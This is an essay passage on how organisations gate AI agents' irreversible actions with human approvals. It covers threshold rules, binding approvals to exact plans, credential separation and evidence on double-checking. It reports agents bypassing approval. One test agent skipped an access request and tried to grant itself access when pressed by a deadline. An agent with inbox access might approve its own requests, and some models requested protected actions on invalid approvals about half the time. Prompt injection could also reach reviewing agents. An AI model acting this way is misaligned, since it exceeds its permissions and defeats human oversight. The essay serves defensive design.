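Such a rule, tied to the system at risk, would also be better than the reported sign-off rule that Amazon denies. It would apply even if nobody knew or disclosed that AI was involved in a change. In the wiki incident, Amazon says the AI supplied advice and not code, so the engineer might not have thought to mention it. The reported rule also covered only junior and mid-level engineers, so a senior engineer's AI-assisted change could have gone ahead without a second opinion.

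### One person with two accounts

Software that enforces an approval rule counts accounts, and one person may control several. An administrator who can reset passwords could reset those of two approvers, log in as each of them, and approve her own request twice.

AWS has changed its product to prevent this. Since February 2026, according to AWS (2026), approvers have had to enter a six-digit code sent to their registered email address when they vote. The code expires after ten minutes and allows three attempts. AWS's user guide also recommends managing approvers' identities in an outside system, so that the administrator of the approval accounts cannot change approvers' passwords and impersonate them.

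An emailed code helps only if the approver alone can read the email. An administrator who also runs the company's mail server might intercept it, and so might an agent with access to the approver's inbox. Summer Yue, for example, gave OpenClaw access to her inbox to tidy it. If an approver did the same and the agent could also open the approval page, it might be able to approve its own requests in the approver's name. Approvers should therefore keep the credentials they vote with, including their email, out of the reach of any agent whose actions they review.

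Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, give a more formal account of what a threshold protects against. Their approvers are signers, each of whom holds a secret key and uses it to sign a claim, for example that a manager has approved a $100 expense. Before it pays, the payment tool checks that the signatures are genuine and recent, that they refer to this payment, and that the signers form a qualified set. It counts repeated signatures from one signer only once. Under a rule of two of three, with signers A, B and C, the qualified sets are {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}, along with all three together. Zhu and colleagues define the "authority cut" of an action as the size of its smallest qualified set:

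authority cut = min |Q|, over all qualified sets Q

The smallest number of signers an attacker has to control to get a false claim through is one under a single-signer rule. It is two under both a two-of-three rule and a rule that requires two particular signers. The two-of-three rule still works when one signer is away, but it gives an attacker three pairs to choose from instead of one.

The definition assumes that different parties control the keys. If signers A and B are two accounts belonging to the same administrator, an attacker needs to compromise only her, and the two-of-three rule protects no better than a single signature. The definition also assumes that honest signers do not sign false claims without support. A person who approves everything breaks that assumption even if no one attacks her account.

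Zhu and colleagues tested the three rules on 80 simulated tasks, with the language model Llama 4 Maverick as the agent requesting the action. When the claim was false, no action went through if the attacker controlled too few signers, and every action went through if the attacker controlled enough. The setup nearly guarantees this result, because the tool refuses any request with too few valid signatures and cannot check whether a claim is true. The researchers also admitted only models that behaved as expected in a pilot, which excluded Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron 3 Super. They describe the result as a check of the mechanism, and it should not count as evidence about agents in general.

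In another experiment, which supports a firmer conclusion, they gave four models false claims with invalid proof of approval. Llama 4 Maverick requested the protected action in 54.2% of cases and Nemotron 3 Super in 52.1%, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude Sonnet 5. The tool refused all of these requests, as designed. An organisation that relies on the agent to notice a missing approval will therefore get very different results depending on the model, whereas a check at the tool works the same way for all of them. These results don't show how well people review requests, because the signers were also simulated.

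The researchers also found that stricter rules may make an agent safe but not very useful. In an earlier experiment with a two-of-three rule, Claude Sonnet 5 almost never used a valid approval, choosing the protected action in only 0.8% of the cases in which the claim was true.

### Managers and subordinates

Two people with separate accounts may still supply only one judgement. Suppose the shop's head of engineering tells an agent to delete the old database and asks a junior engineer on her team to approve it. The junior engineer may doubt that the backup works, but refusing means contradicting the person who decides on his promotion. If he would approve whatever she proposed, his approval adds no second judgement, and in Zhu and colleagues' terms an attacker who controlled her would effectively control both signers.

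Managers can more easily refuse proposals from subordinates, which is an argument for the kind of senior sign-off that the Financial Times reported at Amazon. But a senior manager may not know the system well, and one under pressure to restore service has a reason to approve. Senior sign-off also doesn't help when the most senior person is the one instructing the agent.

The shop can deal with both problems by requiring at least one approver from outside the proposer's reporting line and having the software choose that approver from those on duty. If the head of engineering picks the approver herself, she can choose whoever is least likely to object. A small company may have no one outside the reporting line, but it could still let approvers ask questions or refuse without the proposer learning who did, though in a team of three the proposer can probably guess.

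### Agents that approve other agents

GitHub requires another reviewer for Copilot's pull requests, but that reviewer does not always have to be a person. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announces that Copilot can submit approvals that count toward the number a repository requires. The feature is off by default, but administrators can turn it on for a whole organisation or particular repositories, and can limit it to certain files. If somebody adds changes after Copilot has approved, the approval lapses, just as a human reviewer's does.

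A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. If Copilot's approval also counts on those pull requests, a repository that requires one approval could accept a change that one instance of Copilot wrote and another approved. No human would have to be involved except the person who assigned the task.

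An automated reviewer of this kind is better seen as a policy gate than as an approver. Colleagues can ask a human approver to explain a decision, whereas the reviewing model applies instructions and settings that an administrator gave it in advance. When it approves a change, the organisation is in effect applying a rule that allows changes to certain files if the model finds no fault. GitHub's option to limit Copilot's approvals to certain files fits this description.

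Another reason not to count such approvals is that two agents running on the same model may share its blind spots. If the coding agent wrongly treats a table of orders as no longer in use, a reviewing agent that reads the same code and outdated wiki may make the same mistake. A prompt injection in those files could also reach both agents. Using a different model for the review would probably help, but both agents would still read the same misleading material.

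For some kinds of change, a careful model may well catch more faults than a tired engineer at the end of a shift, which is a good reason to use automated reviewers. The shop can have one examine every proposed change to the database, and let it refuse the change or refer it to people with a note of what looks wrong, without reducing the number of people who must agree. If the shop comes to trust the reviewer enough to do without a human approver for some changes, such as edits to the text of its help pages, it should move those changes to a lower tier. If it kept them in the top tier and counted the model as one of the two approvers, the two-person rule would require only one person to agree.

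## Tying an approval to the exact action

After the right people approve an action, the shop still has to make sure that exact action is the one that runs. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a log line reading "Alice approved" does not identify what Alice approved, the steps that led up to it or the policy in force at the time.

An auditor, or a program, should be able to find out from an approval record who approved what, on what evidence, under which rule, and until when. Suppose the shop's agent again proposes to delete the orders database and rebuild it. This time the staff have closed the order page to customers and made a backup at 10:00, so the repair is defensible. A database engineer approves it at 10:05 and a sales manager at 10:20. The record of the engineer's approval might look like this:

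| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who approved? | The database engineer on duty, from her own account |
| What? | The repair agent's plan, version 1: delete the orders database and rebuild it from the current definition files |
| On what evidence? | The error log, the 10:00 backup report and the plan as her screen displayed it |
| Under which rule? | Version 14 of the shop's rules: one engineer and one sales manager must agree |
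| Until when? | 10:35, for one deletion |

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* also recommends logging when the reviewer received the request and when she answered. It advises storing the evidence, including the agent's reasoning and the possible consequences, before notifying anyone.

### How an approval goes stale

In *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky imagines an employee who approves an agent's purchase of replacement machinery. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet, increases the quantity and changes the shipping address. The employee's approval is genuine, but it was for a different order.

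The shop's plan could change in the same way. At 10:12 the agent might find that the rebuild needs more disk space and add a step that deletes old backups. The target can also change while the plan stays the same. If the plan refers to the database as "orders-live", and a colleague gives that name to a repaired copy at 10:15, the command will destroy the repaired copy instead. Even if the plan and target stay the same, the state of the system may change. If somebody reopens the order page at 10:10 and 60 customers place orders, a deletion that would have lost nothing at 10:05 will destroy 60 orders that were never backed up.

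A content hash can show whether the plan changed after approval. It is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different fingerprint. The shop can store the plan's hash with each approval, compute it again just before the deletion, and refuse to go ahead if the two differ. This check would block the deletion because the agent added a step at 10:12. The plan should also identify the database by its permanent identifier rather than by a name, which somebody could reassign to a different database.

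A hash will not reveal the 60 new orders, since neither the plan nor the identifier has changed. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a work-order system that saves the complete tool call while it waits for approval and then runs the saved copy, so the parameters cannot change. The database still can, so the gate also has to recheck the facts that the approvers relied on, for example that the newest backup is later than the newest order. Some of Pan and Hou's tools can preview an action's effects. With such a tool, the shop could run the preview again just before the action runs and compare it with what the approvers saw.

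Setting an expiry time on an approval leaves less time for the system to change before the action runs. Tsipursky gives the example of a permission that lasts five minutes. The example shop allows 30 minutes because it has to reach two people, and its order page reopened only five minutes after the engineer's approval. Expiry can therefore back up the recheck but not replace it.

A single-use approval lets the action run only once. Without this limit, the agent could reuse the same approvals to delete the rebuilt database if the error came back at 10:30. An agent whose connection drops may not know whether its first attempt worked, and may try again. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes an access-request system that answers an identical retry with the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. The database tool could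 likewise return the result of the first deletion.

After any material change, the agent must make a fresh request. The easiest approach is to define material changes in advance, as European payment law does. Under the rule Gervais cites in *What proof of human presence must mean*, the authentication code for a remote payment must be specific to the amount and the payee, and changing either invalidates the code. A database repair has far more terms than a payment. If the shop hashes the whole plan, correcting a spelling mistake will cancel the approvals, but if it hashes only selected fields, anything outside them can change unnoticed. For a deletion, an occasional unnecessary request is probably better than an unnoticed change.

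Gervais suggests testing this by obtaining a valid approval, then changing the destination, widening the permissions, or letting the approval expire, and checking that the system refuses the request each time.

### Who holds the credential

None of these checks helps if an agent has another route to the database, as the PocketOS agent did. Biometric Update describes a test of an agent that was supposed to file requests for access. A tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, and within seconds the agent skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself.

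Before agents, an action often could not go ahead without the approver's own credential. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the person who approved a change on GitHub typically also held the session token that authorised merging it. Now an agent's process may hold that credential while a person reads the change in another window, so the merge can go ahead whatever the person decides.

The remedy is to give the credential to a separate component that checks for an approval before it acts. In one pattern AWS describes, the workflow pauses, and only the approval application has the credentials to resume it. According to Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows*, a gateway from the identity company HYPR keeps the organisation's tool credentials and issues short-lived tokens, each for one tool.

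Coding agents on an engineer's computer often lack this separation. Bindschaedler and colleagues write that Claude Code and Cursor restrict access to files and the network but typically run terminal commands where they can access the user's credentials. If the shop's engineer keeps the database password on her laptop, any agent she starts there may be able to use it. The shop could remove the password from the laptop, or configure its network to let only the checking component connect to the live database.

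### The four conditions in Guarded Commits

*Guarded Commits* combines these measures in one design. Its approval ledger is a record to which programs can add entries but in which they cannot change old ones. Each entry contains the decision, a snapshot of the evidence, the reviewer's identity, the policy version and the times. A commit adapter, the only component with the credential for the irreversible action, compares the ledger entry with the action it is about to carry out. It goes ahead only if four conditions hold:

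1. The steps that have run match a path in the approved workflow, and that path included the required kind of approval. If the shop's workflow can reach the deletion by two branches, an approval on one branch does not cover the other. The language model never supplies the list of steps itself.
2. The approval was made under the policy version, and with the view of the ledger, that the system fixed when the request began. An approval under last month's one-person rule cannot satisfy a request that began under a two-person rule.
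3. The item that the adapter will act on has the same hash as the item in the approval. If the reviewer edited it, the entry contains hashes of the original, the edit and the result, and the adapter accepts only the result.
4. If the decision came from an earlier approval or an automatic rule, it passes further tests of whether it applies to this case.

If any condition fails, the adapter blocks the action, and the system may request a new human review. But none of the four conditions would catch the 60 new orders, because the design does not freeze the state of outside systems. The shop would have to add its comparison of backups and orders as a final step before the deletion. An attacker who controls the adapter, the ledger service or either of two other components can also defeat the guarantee.

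The researchers tested parts of the design on public records of 271,035 past cases. These were 33,056 code changes by agents, 236,532 machine-translated passages from Wikipedia's translation tool and 1,447 records from a writing assistant. In all 252,386 cases where the record included the item under review, their program rebuilt the item with the same hash. This is a modest result, since an unaltered stored file should always give the same hash. A separate program for checking workflows made no errors on 999 artificial examples, many of which had a missing or misplaced approval step.

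Neither test involved a live agent trying to get past an adapter, and the researchers did not compare their design with an approval system already in use, such as GitHub's. It is therefore unknown whether the design would prevent more harmful actions than existing systems. The researchers claim only to have shown that it is feasible.

### Reusing an earlier decision

The replay is more informative about reuse, which could spare reviewers from deciding the same case twice. In *Guarded Commits*, an earlier decision can replace a new one if the policy version is the same, the earlier reviewer's authority is still valid, and the two cases match exactly after a program removes irrelevant differences such as line endings. The system writes a new ledger entry that points to the original decision. That entry cannot be the source for another reuse.

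Bindschaedler and colleagues counted from the old records how many reviews this would have avoided, and how often the reused decision differed from the one a person had actually made. The last row of the table shows the number of differing decisions divided by the number of avoided reviews.

| | Code changes | Translations | Writing suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews avoided | 0.9% | 16.8% | 72.0% |
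| Different decision, as a share of all cases | 0.04% | 5.3% | 27.6% |
| Different decision, as a share of avoided reviews | about 4% | about 32% | about 38% |

For code, a match required the same repository, the same change and the same results from automatic checks. Reusing approvals on those terms was fairly safe but saved almost no work, because agents rarely submitted the same change twice. Matching was looser for translations, which needed only the same source passage and pair of languages, and for writing suggestions, which needed only the same preceding text and prompt template. Neither match included the model's output, so approval of one translation could carry over to a different translation of the same passage. That probably explains some of the disagreement, although people also make different choices about wording on different days. The public records contained no proof of the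 reviewers' authority, so the full design might have allowed less reuse than these figures suggest.

The researchers also tried automatic rules that skip review for a whole class of cases. A rule for changes to documentation raised the share of code reviews avoided to 8.5%, and only about 1% of the avoided reviews would have ended differently. A rule for short translations in low-risk subjects did much worse, as a person had decided differently in roughly 63% of the additional cases it let through. That rule checked the structure of the text and compared its terminology with a glossary, but it did not check whether the translation read well. Because the ledger recorded which rule had released each passage, the researchers could trace the extra disagreement to the translation rule.

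The shop could safely reuse an approval when the agent resubmits an unchanged correction to a help page after a failed upload. Reuse would be unsafe for deleting the orders database, because the command looks the same every time but the latest backup and the number of new orders change by the minute. A match that ignored those facts would apply one approval to different situations, and a match that included them would hardly ever occur. The shop should therefore exclude the deletion from reuse. AWS similarly advises that higher-risk operations be ineligible for standing permissions or need regular reconfirmation. Where the shop does allow reuse, Gervais would have the record distinguish a fresh human decision from an action that ran under an earlier one.

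### When several people must approve

*Guarded Commits* covers only one source of decision per approval step. Bindschaedler and colleagues expect the four conditions to extend to k-of-n approval, but leave open how to handle approvers' independence, conflicts of interest and escalation, and how to match cases that several people decided.

Extending the adapter to count approvals isn't enough, because the approvals may be for different versions of the plan. Suppose the engineer approves version 1 at 10:05. At 10:20 the manager edits the plan so that the rebuild keeps the table of gift vouchers, then approves version 2. The ledger now contains two approvals, but only the manager has agreed to version 2. Keeping that table might make the rebuild fail, and the engineer was the person most likely to notice.

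The adapter should therefore count only approvals of the version that it is about to run:

number of different eligible people with a valid approval of (this plan, this evidence, this rule) ≥ k

A single reviewer can edit and approve a plan in one step, but when two people must approve, an edit by one creates a plan the other has never seen. The edit should cancel any approvals of version 1. Otherwise a second manager could approve the old version, bring its count to two, and trigger the deletion that the first manager thought needed changing. The engineer then has to review version 2, and under a strict separation of duties the first manager could not approve it, having partly written it. To avoid repeated rounds of review, the shop could collect comments first and open the vote only when nobody wants further changes.

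Both approvers must also base their decisions on the same evidence. Suppose the engineer approves a plan, and then a test at 10:15 finds that nobody can restore the 10:00 backup. The manager may then approve after seeing only the agent's summary, which still mentions a successful backup, so both would have approved the plan without knowing about the failure. The test result should go into a shared evidence file and cancel the engineer's approval, even though the plan is unchanged. The manager doesn't have to read every log, but she should be able to open everything the engineer can, and the hash should cover the whole file. If the engineer learns something important by phone, she has to add it to the file so that the manager can see it too.

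Collecting several approvals takes time, which makes it harder to decide how long each should last. If each approval lasted only ten minutes, the engineer's would expire at 10:15, before the manager answered. The shop's 30-minute limit avoids this, but if the manager approves at 10:34, the engineer's judgement is almost half an hour old when the deletion runs. Checking the system just before the action runs therefore matters more when a rule requires more approvers.

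An approved request should be usable only once, even if it has more approvals than it needs. Suppose four people approve a $10,000 payment that needs two approvals. If the software used up the approvals two at a time, the agent could make the payment twice. Instead, the software should close the request after the first payment and void any unused approvals.

### Proving who approved

A hash identifies the plan but not the person who agreed to it. Asking the manager for approval out of band, through a channel the agent isn't using, can help stop the agent from voting in her name. IBM describes a system, built with the identity companies Auth0 and Yubico, that sends the approver a message such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X". For high-risk actions, she must also tap a YubiKey, a small hardware security key. A tap alone shows only that somebody was at the key, although IBM presents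 it as part of the proof that a specific, verified person authorised the action. Gervais points out that in WebAuthn, a web standard for such devices, checking that someone is present, typically by a touch, is separate from verifying the user with a PIN, a password or a biometric check.

Oracle announced in October 2026 that its Identity Assurance service can use biometrics to check who is approving a sensitive action, such as releasing a payment or changing access permissions, including when an agent proposed it. Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's chief executives, said the aim is to stop an AI from posing as a person to complete approvals, according to ASCII.jp's *オラクルが示す「AIの信頼」への回答* (2026). The announcement includes a disclaimer that it describes Oracle's general product direction and is not a commitment to deliver any function.

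In Oracle's existing face check, the user makes a guided movement, such as following a dot on the screen, while software looks for signs of a live person. The system may repeat the check at random every 7 to 14 days. An earlier check doesn't show who approved a deletion today, so the approval needs its own check. The application must also connect the result of that check to the requested operation, according to Biometric Update's *Oracle plans biometric approval for AI agents, taps OpenAI for security testing*.

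iProov, a company that sells face verification, published an experimental specification in September 2026 that makes this connection. Under its Human Approval and Presence Specification, a system holds the action, shows the person exactly what the agent is about to do, and obtains proof that she is present and approves. In iProov's own service, the named approver passes a face check and the service issues a signed credential that works once, for that action only. If the amount or destination of a payment changes, the credential no longer matches and the system blocks the payment. Other companies can implement the specification with different kinds of proof. So far the account of how well it works is iProov's own.

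The weak point in these schemes is the screen that shows the action to the approver. *PSEA Token Profile* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, ties what a person signs to what a system executes, but it explicitly does not cover cases where a compromised display showed the signer something else. Another draft, *OASNT* (2026), puts two hashes in each approval token, one for the action and one for the text shown to the person. An investigator could then compare the text with the command, although a hash cannot show that anyone read and understood the text. Gervais recommends that the approval screen draw its details from the same structured description that the executing system will enforce. The agent may add its reasons, but the screen should still show the file name and the recipient, not just the agent's assurance that a transfer is safe.

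Gervais also concedes that no such process can prove that a person understood the request, acted freely or decided wisely. The shop's sales manager might read "Delete and rebuild the orders database", pass the face check and tap her key, believing that "rebuild" means the orders will come back, when the definition files restore the tables but not their contents. Tsipursky advises showing the affected records and the consequences on the approval screen. Here the screen would say that 60 orders are in no backup and will be lost. This warning would make her more likely to refuse, but if she approved anyway, the shop would still not know whether she had read it.

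## How much a second approver adds

The sales manager who misunderstands "rebuild" is only one of the shop's two approvers, and the database engineer may still refuse. How much the shop can rely on her depends on what the second approval is meant to prevent and whether she is likely to make the same mistakes as the manager.

### Mistakes, abuse and stolen accounts

A second approver may be meant to catch honest mistakes, stop one person from abusing a position of trust, or limit the damage when an intruder takes over an account. Honest mistakes are usually the hardest of these to catch, because the proposer believes in the request, so nothing about it looks dishonest, and the approver has to know or check what the proposer got wrong.

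A second approver who misses most harmful requests is a poor check on honest mistakes, but he can still limit theft. Suppose a support worker keeps telling the agent to refund $800 to her own card, and a colleague who has to approve each refund notices only one harmful request in five. She may lose her job the first time he questions a refund, and the chance that he lets ten through is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Knowing that someone reviews the refunds may also deter her from starting, which it can't do for honest mistakes.

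An intruder with the engineer's password still needs the manager's approval. Even if the manager knows nothing about databases, she can phone the engineer and ask whether she sent the request. That call would expose the intruder, but it would not reveal a technical fault that the engineer had missed.

A second approver can be worth having for security even if she catches few mistakes. But she has to pay some attention, because an approver who accepts everything will also accept a request from a thief or an intruder.

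### The arithmetic of a threshold

Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of harmful requests and their mistakes are independent, meaning that one reviewer's miss doesn't change the chance that the other misses too. If every request needs both reviewers' approval, the share of harmful requests that get through falls from 20% to 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.

With two approvals out of three reviewers, a harmful request passes if any two of them miss it. There are three ways for exactly two to miss it, which gives 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 9.6%. All three miss it in another 0.8% of cases, so 10.4% get through. In general, for a miss rate m and a threshold of k of n,

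share that passes = sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × m^j × (1 − m)^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j reviewers out of n. Reviewers also refuse sound requests. If each wrongly refuses 5% of them, the same formula gives the share of sound requests that pass, with 0.95 in place of m.

| Approvals needed | Harmful requests that pass | Sound requests that pass |
|---|---|---|
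| One reviewer | 20% | 95% |
| Two of two | 4% | 90% |
| Three of three | 0.8% | 86% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 99% |
| Three of five | 5.8% | 99.9% |
| Two of ten | 62% | Almost 100% |

The figures in the table apply when the shop asks everyone in the group, everyone answers, and a refusal does not stop the request. Under this rule, requiring two approvals from ten people is far worse than using a single reviewer. The chance that none of the ten misses a harmful request is only 10.7%, and the chance that exactly one does is 26.8%. In the remaining 62% of cases, at least two people approve, and the request goes through even if the other eight refuse. A company that adds approvers so that somebody is always available can weaken its rule this way without noticing. The added risk comes from asking all ten people. If the software picked two of them and required both to approve, the chance of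 approving a harmful request would be 4% again.

Requiring approval from two of three reviewers lets through about half as many harmful requests as relying on one reviewer. It also wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of sound requests, compared with 5% for one reviewer. However, each request can take up to three people's time.

A good first reviewer also leaves fewer harmful changes for the second to catch. In the earlier example, one in a thousand database changes was harmful and a second review cost $50. If an independent second reviewer raises the catch rate from 80% to 96%, the second review is worth its cost only if a harmful change would cost more than $312,500.

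### When the reviewers' errors coincide

Two reviewers of the same request are rarely independent. Suppose that in half of all cases some shared cause leads both to the same verdict, as if one person had voted twice, and that they judge independently in the other half. The share of harmful requests that gets through is then

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 4% = 12%

The second reviewer now removes eight percentage points of the harmful requests instead of sixteen, and the loss needed to justify her $50 cost doubles to $625,000. Adding more approvers would not help much. Under the same assumption, 10.4% of harmful requests would still get through with three required approvals, and the share would stay above 10% with any number, because in half of all cases all the approvers still make the same decision.

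The agent itself is an obvious shared cause for the shop's approvers, because both read the summary it writes. Two engineers who learned the system from the same outdated wiki may also share a misconception, even if they have never met. A manager who can see the engineer's vote may defer to it, and the engineer may look less closely because she expects the manager to check the orders.

Two reviewers can make the same errors even when they have no contact and read different material, because some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose half of the harmful requests are obvious and each reviewer misses 2% of them, while the other half are subtle and each reviewer misses 38%. Each reviewer still misses 20% on average, but both miss the same request in about 7% of cases, rather than the 4% expected if their errors were independent. Nearly all of those shared misses are subtle requests. The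 4% figure is therefore probably too optimistic for any real pair of approvers.

### Sagan's warning about redundancy

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many people in the United States wanted more guards at nuclear plants. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, gave three reasons to think more guards could make a plant less secure. Each applies to approvals, though not always in the same way.

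Sagan's first reason is the common-mode error, a single fault that defeats every component at once. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008), which tests Sagan's ideas in a simulation, explains it with aircraft engines. A spare engine helps if another one stops, but it could also catch fire and bring down the aircraft. Similarly, each added guard might be working for the attackers. An approval rule has this problem when the group of approvers grows but the number of approvals required does not. A two-of-ten rule has 45 pairs who could collude or whose passwords an intruder could steal, compared with three pairs under a two-of-three rule. Raising the number required reduces this risk, since one dishonest approver cannot then release anything alone.

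Sagan's second reason, social shirking, is that people make less effort when they believe others will do the job. The third, overcompensation, is that people take more risks because they feel protected. For example, an engineer might let the agent propose a deletion she has not thought through because two colleagues will look at it. The shop might also give the agent wider permissions because it has a two-person rule.

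Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, illustrates shirking with Genesis, a NASA spacecraft that crashed on its return to Earth, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in reviewing the craft. Norman suspects they missed the fault partly because there were so many of them, and thinks fewer reviewers would have had a better chance of catching it. One crash is not enough to establish that, because we don't know from it how many other faults the same reviewers caught. Norman adds that when a safety measure gets in the way of the work, the most dedicated workers find a way around it.

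Several researchers thought that Sagan had gone too far or framed the problem badly, and Ghaffarzadegan summarises some of their replies. Yellman believed that Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. Apostolakis doubted that extra guards count as redundancy, because one guard may not be able to do the whole job if the others fail. That objection fits the shop well, because the sales manager cannot judge a backup and so cannot stand in for the engineer.

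Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, gave the most detailed reply. He argued that a larger force can assign two people to every critical task, which protects against a traitor, and noted that Russia's nuclear weapons guards work under a three-man rule. He also showed how much Sagan's conclusion about shirking depends on the assumed numbers. In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The effectiveness of the whole force peaks at about 84% with two guards and falls to zero with six. If each extra guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the total rises to about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. With a factor of 0.95, it rises to nearly 100% and stays there well past a dozen guards.

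A reviewer working alone misses 20% of harmful requests. By the same reasoning, two independent reviewers break even with that if each misses about 45%, because 0.45 × 0.45 is roughly 20%. So if having a colleague makes each of them relax until their catch rate drops from 80% to below 55%, one reviewer who knows that nobody else is checking would be safer. That drop is large, so shirking alone seems unlikely to make a second approver harmful, but shirking together with shared errors could. If the two reviewers always make the same decision in half of all cases and decide independently in the rest, they break even at a catch rate of about 70%.

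Ghaffarzadegan's simulation supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Common-mode errors caused added redundancy to reduce security, and shirking made the system less efficient and worsened those errors. Overcompensation alone did not make redundancy reduce security. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, and Bunn noted that no public data existed on how strong any of these effects were. He recommended measuring them with mock attacks designed by people outside the guard force. An organisation can test its approvers similarly, and the few measured catch rates for people who answer agents' prompts come from such tests.

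### Double-checks in hospitals

Hospitals have used second checks on routine actions for decades. In many children's wards, for example, two nurses must check a drug before one of them gives it. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li, Raban and colleagues (2021) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The observers recorded how the nurses did each check. A separate reviewer, who did not know which doses had been double-checked, looked for errors by comparing what the nurses gave with the patients' records.

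Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses complied almost every time, but only 36 of the checks (1%) were independent. In 92.5% of cases the check was "primed", meaning the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the dose she had worked out. The remaining 6.5% had an incomplete check or none.

Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between double-checking and errors where the policy required a double-check. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 21% higher. The study therefore cannot rule out a modest benefit from primed checks, and it included too few independent checks (36) to measure their effect. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

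A second check was optional for the other 1,577 doses, and nurses did one about a quarter of the time. The odds of an error were 29% lower for the doses that got a second check, and the errors in those doses were potentially less serious. Perhaps nurses look harder when they ask for a check because something worries them. Nurses who volunteer for extra checks may also be more careful anyway, and an observational study cannot fully separate that from the effect of the check.

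Emergencies make the second check harder. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, hospital staff treated simulated patients, and double-checking caught none of the 29 errors in ordering or preparing drugs that it could have caught. In 14 of those cases, the two nurses checked the step that was wrong and did not notice the error. An approver may likewise read the log line that contains a fault and miss it.

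An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer, 2018), was more encouraging. It found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one. That is 29% fewer errors, well short of the 80% reduction expected from an independent second reviewer who misses 20% of errors.

Koyama and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed ten observational studies, two randomised trials in hospitals and one in a simulated setting. They found too little evidence to say that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the studies that compared the two did not define independent checking or measure how often it happened, so their results don't show whether independent checks fail to reduce errors or hospitals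 rarely carry them out. A later review, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses to Reduce Medication Administration Errors*, cites Koyama and colleagues as finding double-checking ineffective, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports.

When the shop's agent writes "backup verified at 10:00" at the top of its request, it gives both approvers the answer before they check for themselves. This closely resembles the nurses' primed check, though the two settings differ in many ways.

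### Pairs of officials and bribes

The hospital studies don't measure whether a second approver prevents deliberate abuse, because nurses who miss an error aren't trying to do harm. Economists have tested in laboratory experiments whether the four-eyes principle reduces bribery, with mixed results.

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, divided 192 participants at the University of Munich into bribers and officials, though the instructions used neutral words. A briber could offer up to 12 units of money, and the experimenter tripled the offer. An official who accepted could then do the briber a favour or keep the money and do nothing. The favour brought the briber 16 units and cost the official 4 and the public 24. The public's loss either fell on other participants or reduced a donation to Doctors without Borders. The same people played together for ten rounds,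 so an official who took the money and did nothing could expect smaller bribes later.

In some sessions one official decided, and in others two had to agree. The two voted separately first, and if they differed, each saw the other's choice and they voted again. If they still differed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they still disagreed after that, the choice against the corrupt deal won, so either official could veto it.

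A corrupt deal succeeded 25% of the time with one official. With two, it succeeded 47% of the time when each received the full bribe and 42% when they split it. If the two had decided independently, each with the single official's tendency, the figure would have been about 6%. Pairs were more likely than single officials to do the favour in return for a large bribe. Schikora attributes this to two people being better at working out that cooperating with the briber would pay over ten rounds, and to arguments about profit displacing concern for the public in their messages.

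The result should worry anyone who expects a veto to stop collusion, because a veto works only if someone wants to use it. But it doesn't show that pairs of approvers are generally more corrupt, since both officials received the same offer, neither risked punishment, and they had ten rounds to build a profitable relationship. A company's two approvers would be in a similar position if a supplier regularly paid them both off. A support worker who wants to steal $800 would not, because her approver gains nothing unless she recruits him, and asking him is risky. Companies can also easily prevent long partnerships by rotating approvers, as NIST suggests.

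Other experiments had different results. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, added a second person on the briber's side. This made no difference when people played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, found no significant effect of conversation between two officials. Hers is a student seminar paper, so it is only weak evidence that conversation was not what made Schikora's pairs more corrupt.

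### Three approvals at Citibank

On 11 August 2020, three people working for Citibank approved the same mistaken payment. The bank administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. It sent them nearly $900 million, which paid off the loan with the bank's own money. Judge Jesse Furman described how this happened in his 2021 post-trial opinion.

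Citibank's software could handle that day's transaction only as if Revlon were repaying the entire loan. To keep the principal from leaving the bank, staff had to direct it to an internal "wash" account by changing the FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL fields on the form. An employee of Wipro, an outsourcing company, entered the payment and changed only PRINCIPAL. A second Wipro employee checked it, and a Citibank manager gave final approval. Citibank called this a "six-eye" procedure.

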